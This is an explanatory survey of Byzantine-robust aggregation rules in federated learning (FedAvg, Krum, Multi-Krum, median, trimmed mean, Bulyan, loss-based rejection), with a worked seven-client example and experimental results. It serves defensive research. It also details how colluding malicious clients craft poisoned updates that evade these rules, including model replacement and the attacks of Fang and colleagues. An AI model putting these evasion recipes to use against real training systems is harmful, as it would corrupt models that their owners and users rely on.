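# Byzantine-robust aggregation in federated learning: distance-based, prediction-based and trust-bootstrapping rules

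## Federated averaging, malicious clients and three ways to judge an update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners. A central server keeps the model, and its clients may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the resulting changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Google introduced the method in 2017. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and a risk-prediction service at the Chinese bank WeBank among the method's applications.

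Because the server never receives the clients' data, it cannot directly check that an update came from honest training. Byzantine-robust aggregation is the study of how to combine updates so that a minority of bad ones cannot spoil the model. The term "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine component may behave in any way, through malice or a fault. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, name stalled processes and skewed data samples as everyday causes of such behaviour.

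### One round of training

Training runs in rounds of three steps. The server sends the current parameters, a vector w, to n clients. Each client i trains on its own data and returns its update g_i, which is the trained parameters minus the w it received; like w, the update has d entries, one per parameter. The server then applies an aggregation rule, a function that turns the n updates into a single vector g, and moves the model:

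w ← w + α·g

Here α is a global learning rate, in the notation of *FLTrust* (2020). In some papers, clients send gradients instead. A gradient points towards higher loss, so the server subtracts it, but the procedure is otherwise nearly the same.

Experiments differ considerably in scale. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,000 clients, with 25 drawn at random for each of 500 rounds. *Fed-Credit* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2024) used ten clients and 100 rounds.

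The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging. If client i has m_i training examples and all n clients together have m, then

g = (m_1/m)·g_1 + (m_2/m)·g_2 + … + (m_n/m)·g_n

so that a client with twice the data counts twice. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this rule, like any other fixed weighted sum, gives way to a single malicious client. The proof takes one line. Write λ_i for the weight of client i, and suppose that client n wants the result to be some vector U of its own choosing. Let S be the weighted sum of everybody else's updates. Client n needs S + λ_n·g_n = U, and therefore sends

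g_n = (U − S) / λ_n

This has a solution for every U as long as λ_n is not zero. If the weight is smaller, the attacker just has to send a longer vector. The server could set λ_n to zero, but it would have to know which client is malicious, as noted alongside the proof.

The formula requires S, which an attacker may not know, but this hardly matters late in training. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called model replacement. Once the model has nearly converged, the honest updates roughly cancel and S is close to zero, so an attacker who wants to install a model X can send (X − w)/λ_n (taking α as 1). The weights are also vulnerable because they depend on dataset sizes that the server cannot inspect. The same survey lists clients that train on a small dataset but claim it is large to collect a bigger reward. Under FedAvg,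 this lie also gives them more influence over the model.

Chen and colleagues measured how malicious clients affect FedAvg on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. FedAvg reached 69% accuracy when all ten clients were honest. Accuracy fell to 38% when one client reversed the sign of every parameter in its trained model before returning it, and to 10%, the same as random guessing, when two clients did so.

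### What malicious clients do, and what they know

An untargeted attack, like the one just described, makes the model wrong on inputs in general, while a targeted attack aims to change particular answers. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, in which the attacker trains the model to give a chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. Other answers stay intact, so overall accuracy looks normal. Several attackers can also split the trigger and each embed a fragment, which, according to Raj P V and colleagues, usually makes the attack harder to detect than one shared pattern.

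The simplest method is label flipping. A client changes labels in its own training data, for example labeling pictures of a 7 as 1, and then trains as usual. FedAvg withstands this fairly well. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Chen and colleagues, one label-flipping client in ten reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, and accuracy fell to 48% only when there were four. This is probably because ordinary training on flipped labels still produces an update of ordinary size.

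In a crafted update, the attacker writes the vector directly. The early attacks that Li and colleagues describe reverse the honest gradient or fill it with random values. These vectors badly distort an average, but they lie far from honest updates, so a robust rule can discard them. Later attacks stay closer to the honest updates. In Little is Enough, the attacker trains honestly on the data of the clients it controls, computes the mean and standard deviation of the resulting gradients, and sends the mean shifted by a multiple of the standard deviation. If the multiple is small, the result falls within the normal spread of honest updates. In the local model poisoning attack, the attacker estimates which way the global update would move, then solves an optimisation problem to find the malicious updates that push it hardest in the opposite direction under a particular aggregation rule. An attack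 designed with knowledge of the rule in use is called an adaptive attack.

What an attacker can do depends on what it knows. The server sends it the current model. With partial knowledge, it otherwise has only the data and updates of the clients it controls, and must estimate the other clients' updates from them. With full knowledge, it also sees every honest update before choosing its own. Blanchard and colleagues assume the worst case, in which malicious clients know everything, including the aggregation rule, and act together. Few real attackers would know this much, but a guarantee proved under that assumption also holds against weaker attackers.

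The server can try to keep its aggregation rule secret. *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach. Attackers may still identify a fixed rule by trying one attack after another, so the paper proposes that the server draw a rule at random each round from a set that the clients do not know.

Honest clients can send very different updates because their data are usually non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed (IID). Data are IID when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. A children's hospital and a geriatric ward hold different records, so their updates will point in different directions even though neither is cheating. As Chen and colleagues point out, the server has trouble telling this natural variation from manipulation because it cannot sample from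 the clients' datasets. *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) traces the problem to an assumption inherited from data centres, where robust aggregation worked. The methods assumed that poisoned updates lie geometrically far from good ones, which is a weaker assumption when the good updates are scattered.

Non-IID data can also make plain averaging more fragile. Chen and colleagues tested FedAvg on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Without an attacker, it reached 98% accuracy with IID data and 96% with non-IID data. When one client in ten reversed the sign of its updates, accuracy fell to 88% and 67% respectively. But on CIFAR-10, whether the data were IID made practically no difference, so this is a tendency at most.

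### Seven clients and two parameters

The difficulty can be seen in a small numerical example, in which seven clients train a model with two parameters. Their datasets are equal in size, so FedAvg gives each client a weight of one seventh.

| Client | Update | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.0) | honest |
| 2 | (1.0, 0.2) | honest |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.1) | honest |
| 4 | (1.2, 0.0) | honest |
| 5 | (0.0, 1.0) | honest, unusual data |
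| 6 | (−4, 0) | malicious |
| 7 | (−4, 0) | malicious |

The first four updates raise the first parameter by about 1 and barely change the second. Client 5 is also honest, but its data lead to a change in the second parameter and none in the first. Without the attackers, FedAvg would return the mean of the five honest updates, (0.80, 0.26). The attackers' updates shift the mean to (−0.57, 0.19), so the first parameter falls when it should rise.

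One attacker would have been enough to reverse the honest mean exactly. If client 7 dropped out, client 6 could apply the formula above and send (−8.8, −2.86), which would make the mean of the remaining six updates (−0.80, −0.26).

Zhao and colleagues define robustness by two conditions that make "backwards" precise. First, the rule's output must form an acute angle with the honest mean, meaning their inner product is positive. In the example it is (−0.57)(0.80) + (0.19)(0.26), about −0.41, so the plain mean fails. Second, the squared distance between the output and the honest mean may be at most a fixed multiple of the variance among the honest updates. Here the squared distance is 1.89 and the variance is 0.32, a ratio of about six. The plain mean cannot satisfy this condition for any fixed multiple, because clients 6 and 7 can raise the ratio without limit by sending larger updates, such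 as (−400, 0) instead of (−4, 0).

Client 5 accounts for three quarters of the honest variance, and without this client the variance would fall from 0.32 to 0.03. One honest client with unusual data therefore accounts for most of the error that this second condition allows a robust rule.

### Where the server gets its reference

In practice the server doesn't know the honest mean, so it has to judge updates against a substitute. The rules differ mainly in where that substitute comes from. *AGRAMPLIFIER* (Gong, Shen and colleagues, 2023) sorts the widely used rules into three families, which are distance-based, prediction-based and trust bootstrapping-based.

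A distance-based rule compares each client's update with those of the other clients. The server measures the Euclidean distance or the angle between updates and drops or discounts the outliers. Krum, which selects the update with the closest neighbours, is one such rule. Gong and colleagues also include the median in this group, which the server computes separately for each parameter. In the example, clients 6 and 7 stand out by a wide margin and client 5 by a smaller one.

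A prediction-based rule judges an update by its effect on the model's predictions rather than its distance from other updates. The server holds a validation dataset of clean labelled examples, tries the update on the model and rejects it if loss or error on those examples goes up. Client 5's update may well pass this test, provided the validation dataset contains examples like the client's own.

Trust bootstrapping also starts from clean examples, called the root dataset, but the server runs its own local training on them to obtain an update g_0. It gives each client a trust score based on how well the client's update g_i agrees with g_0, then uses the scores as weights in an average. The name comes from the subtitle of *FLTrust*, which introduced the rule that Gong and colleagues treat as typical of the family.

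The same paper sets three goals for a rule in any family. Robustness means that malicious updates reduce the model's accuracy as little as possible. Fidelity means that the rule comes close to FedAvg's accuracy when nobody attacks, so a server that discarded every update would be safe from attackers but would have no fidelity. Efficiency means that the computation stays manageable with many clients and large models.

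The three-way grouping is one of several, and papers put the same rule under different names. The benchmark *ATR-Bench* (2025) also has its own scheme. The table compares where each source puts Krum; the entry-by-entry or geometric medians and the trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values before averaging); and comparison with a server update, as in FLTrust.

| Source | Krum | Medians, trimmed mean | Server update |
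|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues, 2023 | distance | distance | trust bootstrapping |
| Chen and colleagues | distance | statistics | performance |
| Li and colleagues | statistical features | statistical features | performance |
| *ATR-Bench* | distance | statistics | proxy data |
| Gong and colleagues, 2025 | distance | dimension-wise | weighted aggregation |
| Raj P V and colleagues | statistical features | statistical features | client evaluation |

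The median and the trimmed mean can reasonably be classed separately from Krum. Both work on one parameter at a time and never compute a distance between two whole updates, so they may use a client's value for one parameter and discard its value for the next. Krum accepts or rejects each update as a whole. But all three judge a client's update against those of the other clients, so a server with no clean data can run any of them.

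The label "performance-based" is harder to defend as a description of FLTrust's procedure, because the server compares the directions of updates and never measures how well a client's update predicts anything. The label fits in one respect, since FLTrust and the loss-based tests both need clean examples on the server. Grouping them by that requirement may be more useful to someone deciding whether such a rule is feasible at all.

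"Prediction-based" is the loosest of the three terms. Gong and colleagues apply it to FLDetector, a detector by Zhang and others in which the server predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags the client if its updates disagree with the predictions over several rounds. FLDetector uses the client's own past as its reference rather than a validation dataset, and the scheme has no category for this fourth source. The same family includes LoMar, which scores an update by how neighbouring updates are distributed around it. If rules were classified by their source of reference, LoMar would be distance-based. A 2025 regrouping, also led by Gong, places FLDetector among the "validation-based" rules, so the new label is ambiguous too.

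Some defences need no reference update. Under norm-bounding, which the 2025 paper lists separately, the server sets a maximum length T and shrinks any longer update to that length before averaging the updates. If T in the example were 1.2, the length of the longest honest update, the two malicious vectors would shrink from (−4, 0) to (−1.2, 0) and the mean of all seven would become (0.23, 0.19). Training would move forwards again, in steps about a third as long as the honest mean.

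## Filtering by distance between updates

Distance-based rules assume that most clients are honest and hold similar data, so their updates lie close together and a distant one is suspect. Blanchard and colleagues showed that picking the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest withstands one malicious client but not two. This rule picks the update closest to the mean of all the updates, so one attacker can shift the mean with a very large update while a second sends the new mean. In the seven-client example, client 6 could send (−40, 0) and client 7 could send (−6.00, 0.22), the mean of the other six updates. The rule would then pick client 7's update.

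The server could instead examine every group of n − f updates and keep the most compact one. This is more robust, but with 100 clients, 20 of them attackers, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ such groups, too many to check.

### Krum

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, also uses the distances between updates, but counts only those to an update's nearest neighbours. The server proceeds as follows:

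1. Compute the squared distance ‖g_i − g_j‖² for every pair of clients.
2. For each client i, find the n − f − 2 updates closest to g_i and add up their squared distances. The sum is the client's score, s(i).
3. Return the update with the lowest score as the result of the round. If several clients tie, take the one with the smallest number.

In the example n is 7 and f is 2, so each score covers three neighbours.

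| Client | Three nearest clients | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.13 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 4 | 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.17 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.27 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.17 = 0.29 |
| 5 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.45 + 1.64 + 2.00 = 5.09 |
| 6 | 7, 5, 3 | 0 + 17.00 + 23.05 = 40.05 |
| 7 | 6, 5, 3 | 0 + 17.00 + 23.05 = 40.05 |

Each attacker has one neighbour at distance zero, its accomplice, but its other two neighbours have to be honest clients, which are far away. Krum returns client 1's update, (1.0, 0.0), and client 5 has no influence on the result.

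The proof depends on the number n − f − 2 because it leaves f + 1 other clients outside each client's neighbourhood. At most f clients are malicious, so at least one of those outside is honest. Any malicious update among an honest client's neighbours is therefore no farther away than some honest update. If Krum selects a malicious update, that update's score is no higher than the honest clients' scores, which are limited by how widely the honest updates spread. Krum may well pick an attacker's update, but only one that lies reasonably close to the honest ones.

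Later papers often count neighbours slightly differently. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a version of Krum that ignores only the f farthest updates, so each client keeps one more neighbour. In the example, client 5 becomes the fourth neighbour of each of the first four clients. Client 3 is the closest of the four to client 5 and now has the lowest score, so Krum selects its update, (0.8, 0.1), instead.

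Because Krum uses a single client's update, it loses the benefit of averaging even when nobody attacks. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, trained neural networks with 100 clients and measured each model's error rate on test images. Without an attack, the error rate on MNIST was 0.04 with plain averaging and 0.11 with Krum. On CH-MNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue from colorectal cancer patients, it was 0.09 with averaging and 0.29 with Krum.

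### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum recovers some of this loss by averaging m updates with low scores. Blanchard and colleagues describe one version, in which the server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has m winners. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the other, which takes less computation because the server computes the scores only once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. Blanchard and colleagues had mentioned this version as an alternative, but left open whether it was robust.

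With m = 4 and a single pass, the example gives (1.0, 0.075), the mean of the first four clients. With m = 5, which is n − f, the server also includes client 5 and obtains (0.80, 0.26), which is exactly the honest mean and the best possible result here. This result depends on both attackers scoring worse than client 5, and an attacker who knows even roughly how the rule works can easily avoid scoring that badly.

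### Median and trimmed mean

For each parameter, the server sorts the n values that the clients propose. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if n is even. The trimmed mean drops the b highest and b lowest values and averages the remaining n − 2b. b must be at least the number of attackers, since otherwise an extreme value can remain in the average.

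In the example, the sorted values are −4, −4, 0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2 for the first parameter and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 for the second. The median is (0.8, 0.0). The trimmed mean drops two values at each end, then averages 0, 0.8 and 1.0 for the first parameter and 0, 0 and 0.1 for the second, which gives (0.6, 0.03).

Client 5 does badly under both rules because they ignore the one distinctive value in its update, the 1.0 in the second parameter, which is an extreme value. The honest mean for that parameter is 0.26, but the median is 0 and the trimmed mean is 0.03. The trimmed mean keeps client 5's 0 in the first parameter, but this only slows the other clients' progress.

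The attackers also have some influence even though the trimmed mean discards both their values. Their two values are the lowest, so they are the only ones trimmed from the bottom, while trimming from the top removes two honest values, 1.2 and 1.0. This moves the first parameter from 0.8 to 0.6. Sending −0.1 instead of −4 would have the same effect and look much more ordinary.

### Geometric median, centred clipping and cosine filtering

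The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances instead, and the squaring gives distant updates much more influence. Each update pulls on the geometric median with equal force, however far away it is, so an attacker gains nothing by sending (−400, 0) instead of (−4, 0). There is no general formula for the geometric median, so the server has to find it by successive approximation. In the example, it is client 3's update, (0.8, 0.1).

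Centred clipping is similar to norm-bounding, except that the server limits each update's distance from a reference point v, usually the previous round's result, rather than the update's length. The server shortens any difference g_i − v longer than τ to length τ, averages the differences and adds the average to v. With v = (0.9, 0.1) and τ = 1, one step gives (0.57, 0.18). This keeps more of client 5's contribution than the median does, but each attacker's difference still enters the average at the full length τ.

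Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) filters updates by direction. The server averages the updates and computes the cosine similarity between each update and the average, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. It drops the updates whose similarity is too far from the median similarity, and repeats the procedure until it finds no more outliers. In the example, the attackers dominate the first average, so their similarity to it is 0.95, while clients 1 to 4 have similarities between −0.87 and −0.95. Dropping the lowest values would therefore remove clients 1 to 4 first. The median is −0.87, and the attackers are farthest from it, so the server drops them before client 5. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so an overlong update in an ordinary direction passes this test.

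### What the proofs guarantee

The guarantee for Krum concerns one round. Blanchard and colleagues assume that the honest clients' gradients are independent draws from a single distribution, with the true gradient G as its mean and dσ² as its variance, so that σ is the typical noise per parameter. They also require n > 2f + 2 and

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖G‖

where

η(n, f) = √( 2 · [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ] )

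Under these conditions, Krum's expected output forms an acute angle with G, whatever the malicious clients send. The result also bounds how much the output can fluctuate. Together with some conditions on the loss function and learning rate, these two properties imply that training reaches a region where the loss surface is almost flat.

The inequality is hard to satisfy. For 100 clients and 20 attackers, η is about 36, so the noise in an honest gradient must be less than a thirty-sixth of the true gradient's length. Clients can reduce the noise by computing each gradient on more examples, but it falls only with the square root of that number. If the noise and gradient were equally long at first, each client would need about 1,300 times as many examples per step. The condition also fails near an optimum, where the gradient shrinks to zero but the noise does not. The theorem therefore guarantees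 only that training reaches a nearly flat region, in which attackers can still bias the updates. In the seven-client example, η is 7.3 and the honest spread is 0.56, so their product is about 4.1, which exceeds the honest mean's length of 0.84. Krum returned a sensible vector there, but the theorem does not guarantee that result.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, ask how far the finished model is from the best one. Suppose that each of the n clients has k examples, all drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum. For the trimmed mean, the error is then of the order of

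(f/n)/√k + 1/√(nk)

The left-hand term is the error caused by the attackers, and the right-hand term is the sampling error that would remain without them. Yin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate, except in logarithmic factors and the dependence on d.

The median has an additional error of order 1/k, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. This error hardly matters if each client has at least as many examples as there are clients. But the median needs milder assumptions, since it requires gradients with bounded variance and skewness, while the proof for the trimmed mean requires extreme values to become exponentially rare. The median also doesn't need an estimate of the number of attackers.

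These rates leave out the number of parameters, d. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the rates' dependence on d may not be the best possible. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the two rules with the best estimators known when only the covariance of the gradients is bounded, and finds them worse by a factor of √d, which is a thousand for a model with a million parameters. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) recommends the two rules as simple, fast and accurate in low dimensions.

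Even an optimal rate is little help in estimating the damage to a particular system. Fang and colleagues point out that the notation ignores constants, so 1/√k and 100/√k count as the same rate. With 100 clients, 20 attackers and 600 examples per client, the attackers' term is about 0.008, but the theorem would still hold if the actual error were 0.8. The result describes how the error falls as the clients collect more data, not how large it is with the data they have. It also assumes that all clients draw from the same distribution, which federated clients seldom do.

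Alongside the proof, Yin and colleagues tested the median and trimmed mean on MNIST, dividing the data among 40 machines, two of which replaced every label y with 9 − y. The attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 88.0% to 76.8%, a greater loss than Chen and colleagues later saw from label flipping. Under the same attack, accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. The attack was weak, though, because the malicious machines computed their gradients in the usual way and did not try to exploit the aggregation rule.

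### The robustness coefficient of Multi-Krum

Bareilles and colleagues drop the assumption about a common distribution and look for the worst case directly. Their measure, the robustness coefficient κ*, builds on the earlier condition that limits a rule's squared error to a fixed multiple of the honest variance. κ* is the smallest multiple that always suffices:

κ* = the supremum of ‖output − mean of S‖² / variance of S

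The supremum is the least upper bound over all possible updates and over every group S of n − f clients that might be the honest ones. Earlier papers proved that some multiple κ was large enough, but different proofs gave different values for the same rule. *Fixing by Mixing*, for example, gives 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) for its variant of Krum. κ* is a property of the rule rather than of a proof, so one can use it to compare two rules if one can calculate it for both.

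Bareilles and colleagues have so far found only bounds on κ*, not its exact value. For Krum, they lower the upper bound slightly, from 6 to about 5.83 times (n − f)/(n − 2f). For 100 clients with 10 attackers, their formulas place κ* between 1.20 and 6.56 for Krum, and between 0.50 and 2.62 for Multi-Krum with m = 90. No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 here. Multi-Krum's upper bound is much lower than Krum's, which fits practitioners' preference for it, but the ranges overlap, so the bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust in this setting. The upper bound also improves only once m is large enough, which means more than about 17% of the clients when attackers are few.

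In the cases behind the lower limits, no client sends an unusual value. The Krum case has one parameter and 90 honest clients, of whom 49 propose 1 and 41 propose 0. Ten attackers also propose 0, which brings that group to 51, so Krum returns 0 although the honest mean is 0.54. In the Multi-Krum case, 80 honest clients propose 0 and ten propose −1, while the ten attackers propose a value just below 1. The attackers are slightly closer to the majority than the ten honest outliers are, so they take the outliers' places in the average. The result is about 0.11 when it should be −0.11. In the seven-client example, the attackers would displace client 5 in the same way if they moved slightly closer to the others than client 5 is.

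Bareilles and colleagues present their result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. It is the first for the single-pass version and this kind of measure. Blanchard and colleagues had sketched a proof for the repeated version, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had proved a bound for a close variant of the single-pass version under a different definition of robustness. Nobody has yet calculated κ* for the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, which the 2026 paper leaves as an open problem.

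Even when κ* is finite, the step can go in the wrong direction. If the honest clients' updates differ widely, a modest multiple of their variance can exceed the squared length of their mean. In the seven-client example, this happens at a multiple of about 2.2, and the lower limit for Multi-Krum with the same numbers of clients and attackers is 2.7.

### Colluders who stay close to the honest updates

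The main weakness of this family is that closeness to other updates is only indirect evidence of honesty, and colluding attackers can create it by sending similar updates. Suppose clients 6 and 7 both send (0.8, −0.1) instead of (−4, 0). Each of their updates is at squared distance 0 from the other, 0.04 from client 3's and 0.05 from client 1's, so each scores 0.09. The lowest honest score is 0.13, so Krum picks an attacker's update, and the second parameter falls although no honest update would have lowered it.

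The harm here is slight because the result still points roughly the right way. In two dimensions, attackers must keep their updates so close to the honest ones that they can achieve little. A rough calculation shows that they have much more room with a large model.

If honest updates vary independently in each of d parameters with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ², because both contain noise. Attackers can instead send an estimate of the honest mean, which contains very little noise, plus a shift of zσ in every parameter. The squared distance between this malicious update and an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ². When z is below 1, the malicious update is therefore closer to the honest updates than the honest updates are to each other.

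Now suppose 20 of 100 clients are attackers sending the same vector. Krum counts 78 neighbours. For an attacker, 19 of these are other attackers at distance zero and 59 are honest clients, so its score is 59(1 + z²)dσ². Once z exceeds 1, an honest client's nearest neighbours are all honest and its score is about 156dσ². Krum therefore selects the attackers' vector for any z up to about 1.28. At that limit, each parameter moves by an amount that looks like ordinary variation, but the total displacement is 1.28σ√d, or 1,280σ for a model with a million parameters. An honest client's noise also has length σ√d, but its direction changes each round, so it largely cancels over time, while the attackers can push the same way in every round. This is essentially how the Little is Enough attack works.

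They can also concentrate the displacement on a few parameters, because Euclidean distance combines the differences across all parameters. In the same calculation, an update could be wrong by 1,280σ in one parameter and still be selected if it matched the honest mean in all the others. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) built an attack that exploits this and found it highly effective against existing rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their remedy, Bulyan, combines selection by distance with a check on every parameter.

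*FedGraM* (2025), a paper on a different defence, describes Bulyan in two stages:

1. Apply a base rule such as Krum to the received updates, move the update closest to its output into a selected set, and repeat until the set holds θ = n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter, find the median of the θ selected values and average the θ − 2f values closest to it.

An update that is ordinary overall but extreme in one parameter may pass the first stage, but the second stage will discard the extreme value. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this reduces the attacker's leeway to the order of 1/√d, and report that training converged as if it had used only honest gradients. They note that this requires larger batches.

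Bulyan needs many honest clients. The usual condition is n ≥ 4f + 3, so the seven-client example is too small for two attackers, because the first stage would select three updates and the second would have to average −1 values. Published versions differ in their counts. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) selects n − 2f − 2 updates and averages n − 4f − 2 values per parameter. With 11 clients and two attackers, it averages one value per parameter, whereas the version above averages three. Both versions discard most of what an honest client with unusual data contributes.

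### The attacks of Fang and colleagues

Until 2019, most tests of these rules used random vectors or flipped labels. Fang and colleagues were the first to design attacks systematically for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. In their standard setting, 100 clients train on MNIST and 20 of them are malicious. The data are moderately non-IID, with clients split into ten groups, one for each digit, and each image assigned to its own digit's group with probability 0.5. Each client takes one training step per round on a batch of 32 images. The server knows the exact number of attackers, which few real servers do, and sets its rule accordingly.

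These are the local model poisoning attacks mentioned earlier, which push the global model against its expected direction. The attackers determine whether each parameter would be expected to rise or fall. With partial knowledge, they estimate this from what their own 20 clients would have sent after training honestly. In one experiment with a neural network, the estimate was right for 76% of the parameters.

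To attack Krum, one attacker takes the model it received from the server and shifts every parameter by the same amount λ in the harmful direction. The attacker starts with the largest λ that could succeed, simulates Krum, and halves λ until Krum selects the crafted model. The other 19 attackers help it get selected by sending models within a distance of 0.01 of it. They avoid exact copies because the server could easily spot those. The largest possible λ depends on the distances among the honest models and between them and the current global model, so attackers can use a larger λ when honest clients disagree more.

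The attack on the trimmed mean and the median needs no search. If a parameter would otherwise rise, all the attackers send values at or just below the lowest honest value. If it would fall, they send values at or just above the highest. With partial knowledge, they estimate these limits as three to four standard deviations from the mean of their own clients' values. The attack affects every parameter in the way that clients 6 and 7 affected the first one in the example.

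Logistic regression is a simple classifier with a convex loss, for which the rules have theoretical guarantees. With Krum, its error rose from 0.14 to 0.72 when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 0.80 with full knowledge. With the trimmed mean, the error rose from 0.12 to 0.23 and 0.52, and with the median from 0.13 to 0.19 and 0.29. Random vectors and flipped labels barely affected any of the three rules. With a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images in ten classes, Krum's error under partial knowledge reached 0.90, the same as random guessing.

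Krum probably did worst because it uses only one client's update each round, so the attackers control the model completely whenever Krum selects one of theirs. The median and trimmed mean always mix in honest values. Error rates were higher on the tissue images, which have 4,096 pixels each, than on most other datasets, and lower on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. This agrees with the argument about dimension, but it is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in size and number of classes.

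Fang and colleagues tested how much keeping the aggregation rule secret protects the server. They crafted partial-knowledge attacks for one rule and used them against others, again with logistic regression on MNIST. The table gives the resulting error rates.

| Attack designed for | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Krum | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

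The attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. This fits the calculation above, because an update three or four standard deviations out in every parameter is several times as far from the honest updates, in squared distance, as they are from each other. The attack designed for Krum raised the error rates of the other two rules by only 0.03 and 0.05. An attacker's uncertainty about the rule therefore helps the defender, but less when the choice is between the trimmed mean and the median, which share a weakness. Fang and colleagues also report that attacks on Krum carry over to Bulyan, which uses Krum for its selection.

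These experiments favour the attacker in some ways. In the standard setting, 20% of clients are malicious, which is a large share, and they attack in every round. The attacks became effective once attackers made up more than 10 to 15% of the clients. The damage shrank when clients trained for longer between rounds, since their models then differed less, but with ten local steps the median's error was still more than 30% higher than without an attack. Cutting more values from the trimmed mean also reduced the damage, but slightly lowered accuracy when nobody attacked. Keeping the best model from all rounds instead of the last one hardly helped Krum, whose error with a neural network on MNIST was still 0.69. Fang and colleagues therefore tried adding a test on held-out data to reject harmful models before aggregation.

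### Cost to the server

FedAvg reads each update once, so its computation grows as nd. Krum compares the updates from every pair of clients across all d parameters. Blanchard and colleagues give its total computation as order n²(d + log n), which in practice means n²d because d is much larger than log n. The work therefore grows linearly with model size but quadratically with the number of clients. For a model with a million parameters, 100 clients require 4,950 comparisons and about 5 billion squared differences per round, which is modest for a server. With 1,000 clients, the number of squared differences rises to about 500 billion.

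Single-pass Multi-Krum takes practically the same amount of computation as Krum, since it only adds an average. The repeated version runs Krum m times. Bulyan repeats Krum n − 2f times, and Fang and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because it scaled poorly. Storing the pairwise distances and reusing them in later repetitions removes much of the extra computation, but the initial distance calculation still scales as n²d.

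The median and trimmed mean sort n values for each parameter, which takes on the order of d·n·log n operations. They need no pairwise distances and can process the parameters in separate blocks, so they remain practical with many more clients. Centred clipping and AFA take about d·n operations for each pass over the updates, as does each approximation step for the geometric median. None of these rules requires clients to compute or send anything extra.

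## Filtering by performance on held-out data

The held-out test that Fang and colleagues added to Krum, the trimmed mean and the median uses validation examples that no client controls. Attackers who collude to place their updates close together still cannot change these examples, so the test can in principle work even when most clients are malicious, which no distance-based rule can do. However, it measures only how an update affects the examples the server happens to hold.

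### Leaving out one client at a time

Fang and colleagues started from two older defences, RONI (Reject on Negative Impact) and TRIM, which remove bad examples from a training set. Their versions remove clients' updates instead. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) and loss-function-based rejection (LFR) both run on top of an ordinary aggregation rule, such as averaging or the trimmed mean:

1. Aggregate all n updates and measure the resulting model's error rate (for ERR) or loss (for LFR) on the validation dataset.
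2. For each client i, aggregate the other n − 1 updates and measure again.
3. Subtract the result without client i from the result with everyone. A positive difference means that client i makes the model worse.
4. Drop the f clients with the largest differences and aggregate the rest.

A combined version, Union, drops every client that either ERR or LFR would drop.

In the seven-client example, suppose the current parameters are (0, 0) and the validation loss is half the squared distance to (2, 1), the point that fits the validation data best. Averaging all seven updates moves the parameters to (−0.57, 0.19) and raises the loss from 2.5 to 3.64.

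| Client left out | Average of the others | Loss | Impact of including the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.83, 0.22) | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| 2 | (−0.83, 0.18) | 4.35 | −0.71 |
| 3 | (−0.80, 0.20) | 4.24 | −0.60 |
| 4 | (−0.87, 0.22) | 4.42 | −0.78 |
| 5 | (−0.67, 0.05) | 4.01 | −0.37 |
| 6 or 7 | (0.00, 0.22) | 2.31 | +1.33 |

With f = 2, LFR drops the two attackers and returns (0.80, 0.26), the honest mean. Client 5, which had no influence under Krum, keeps its full weight.

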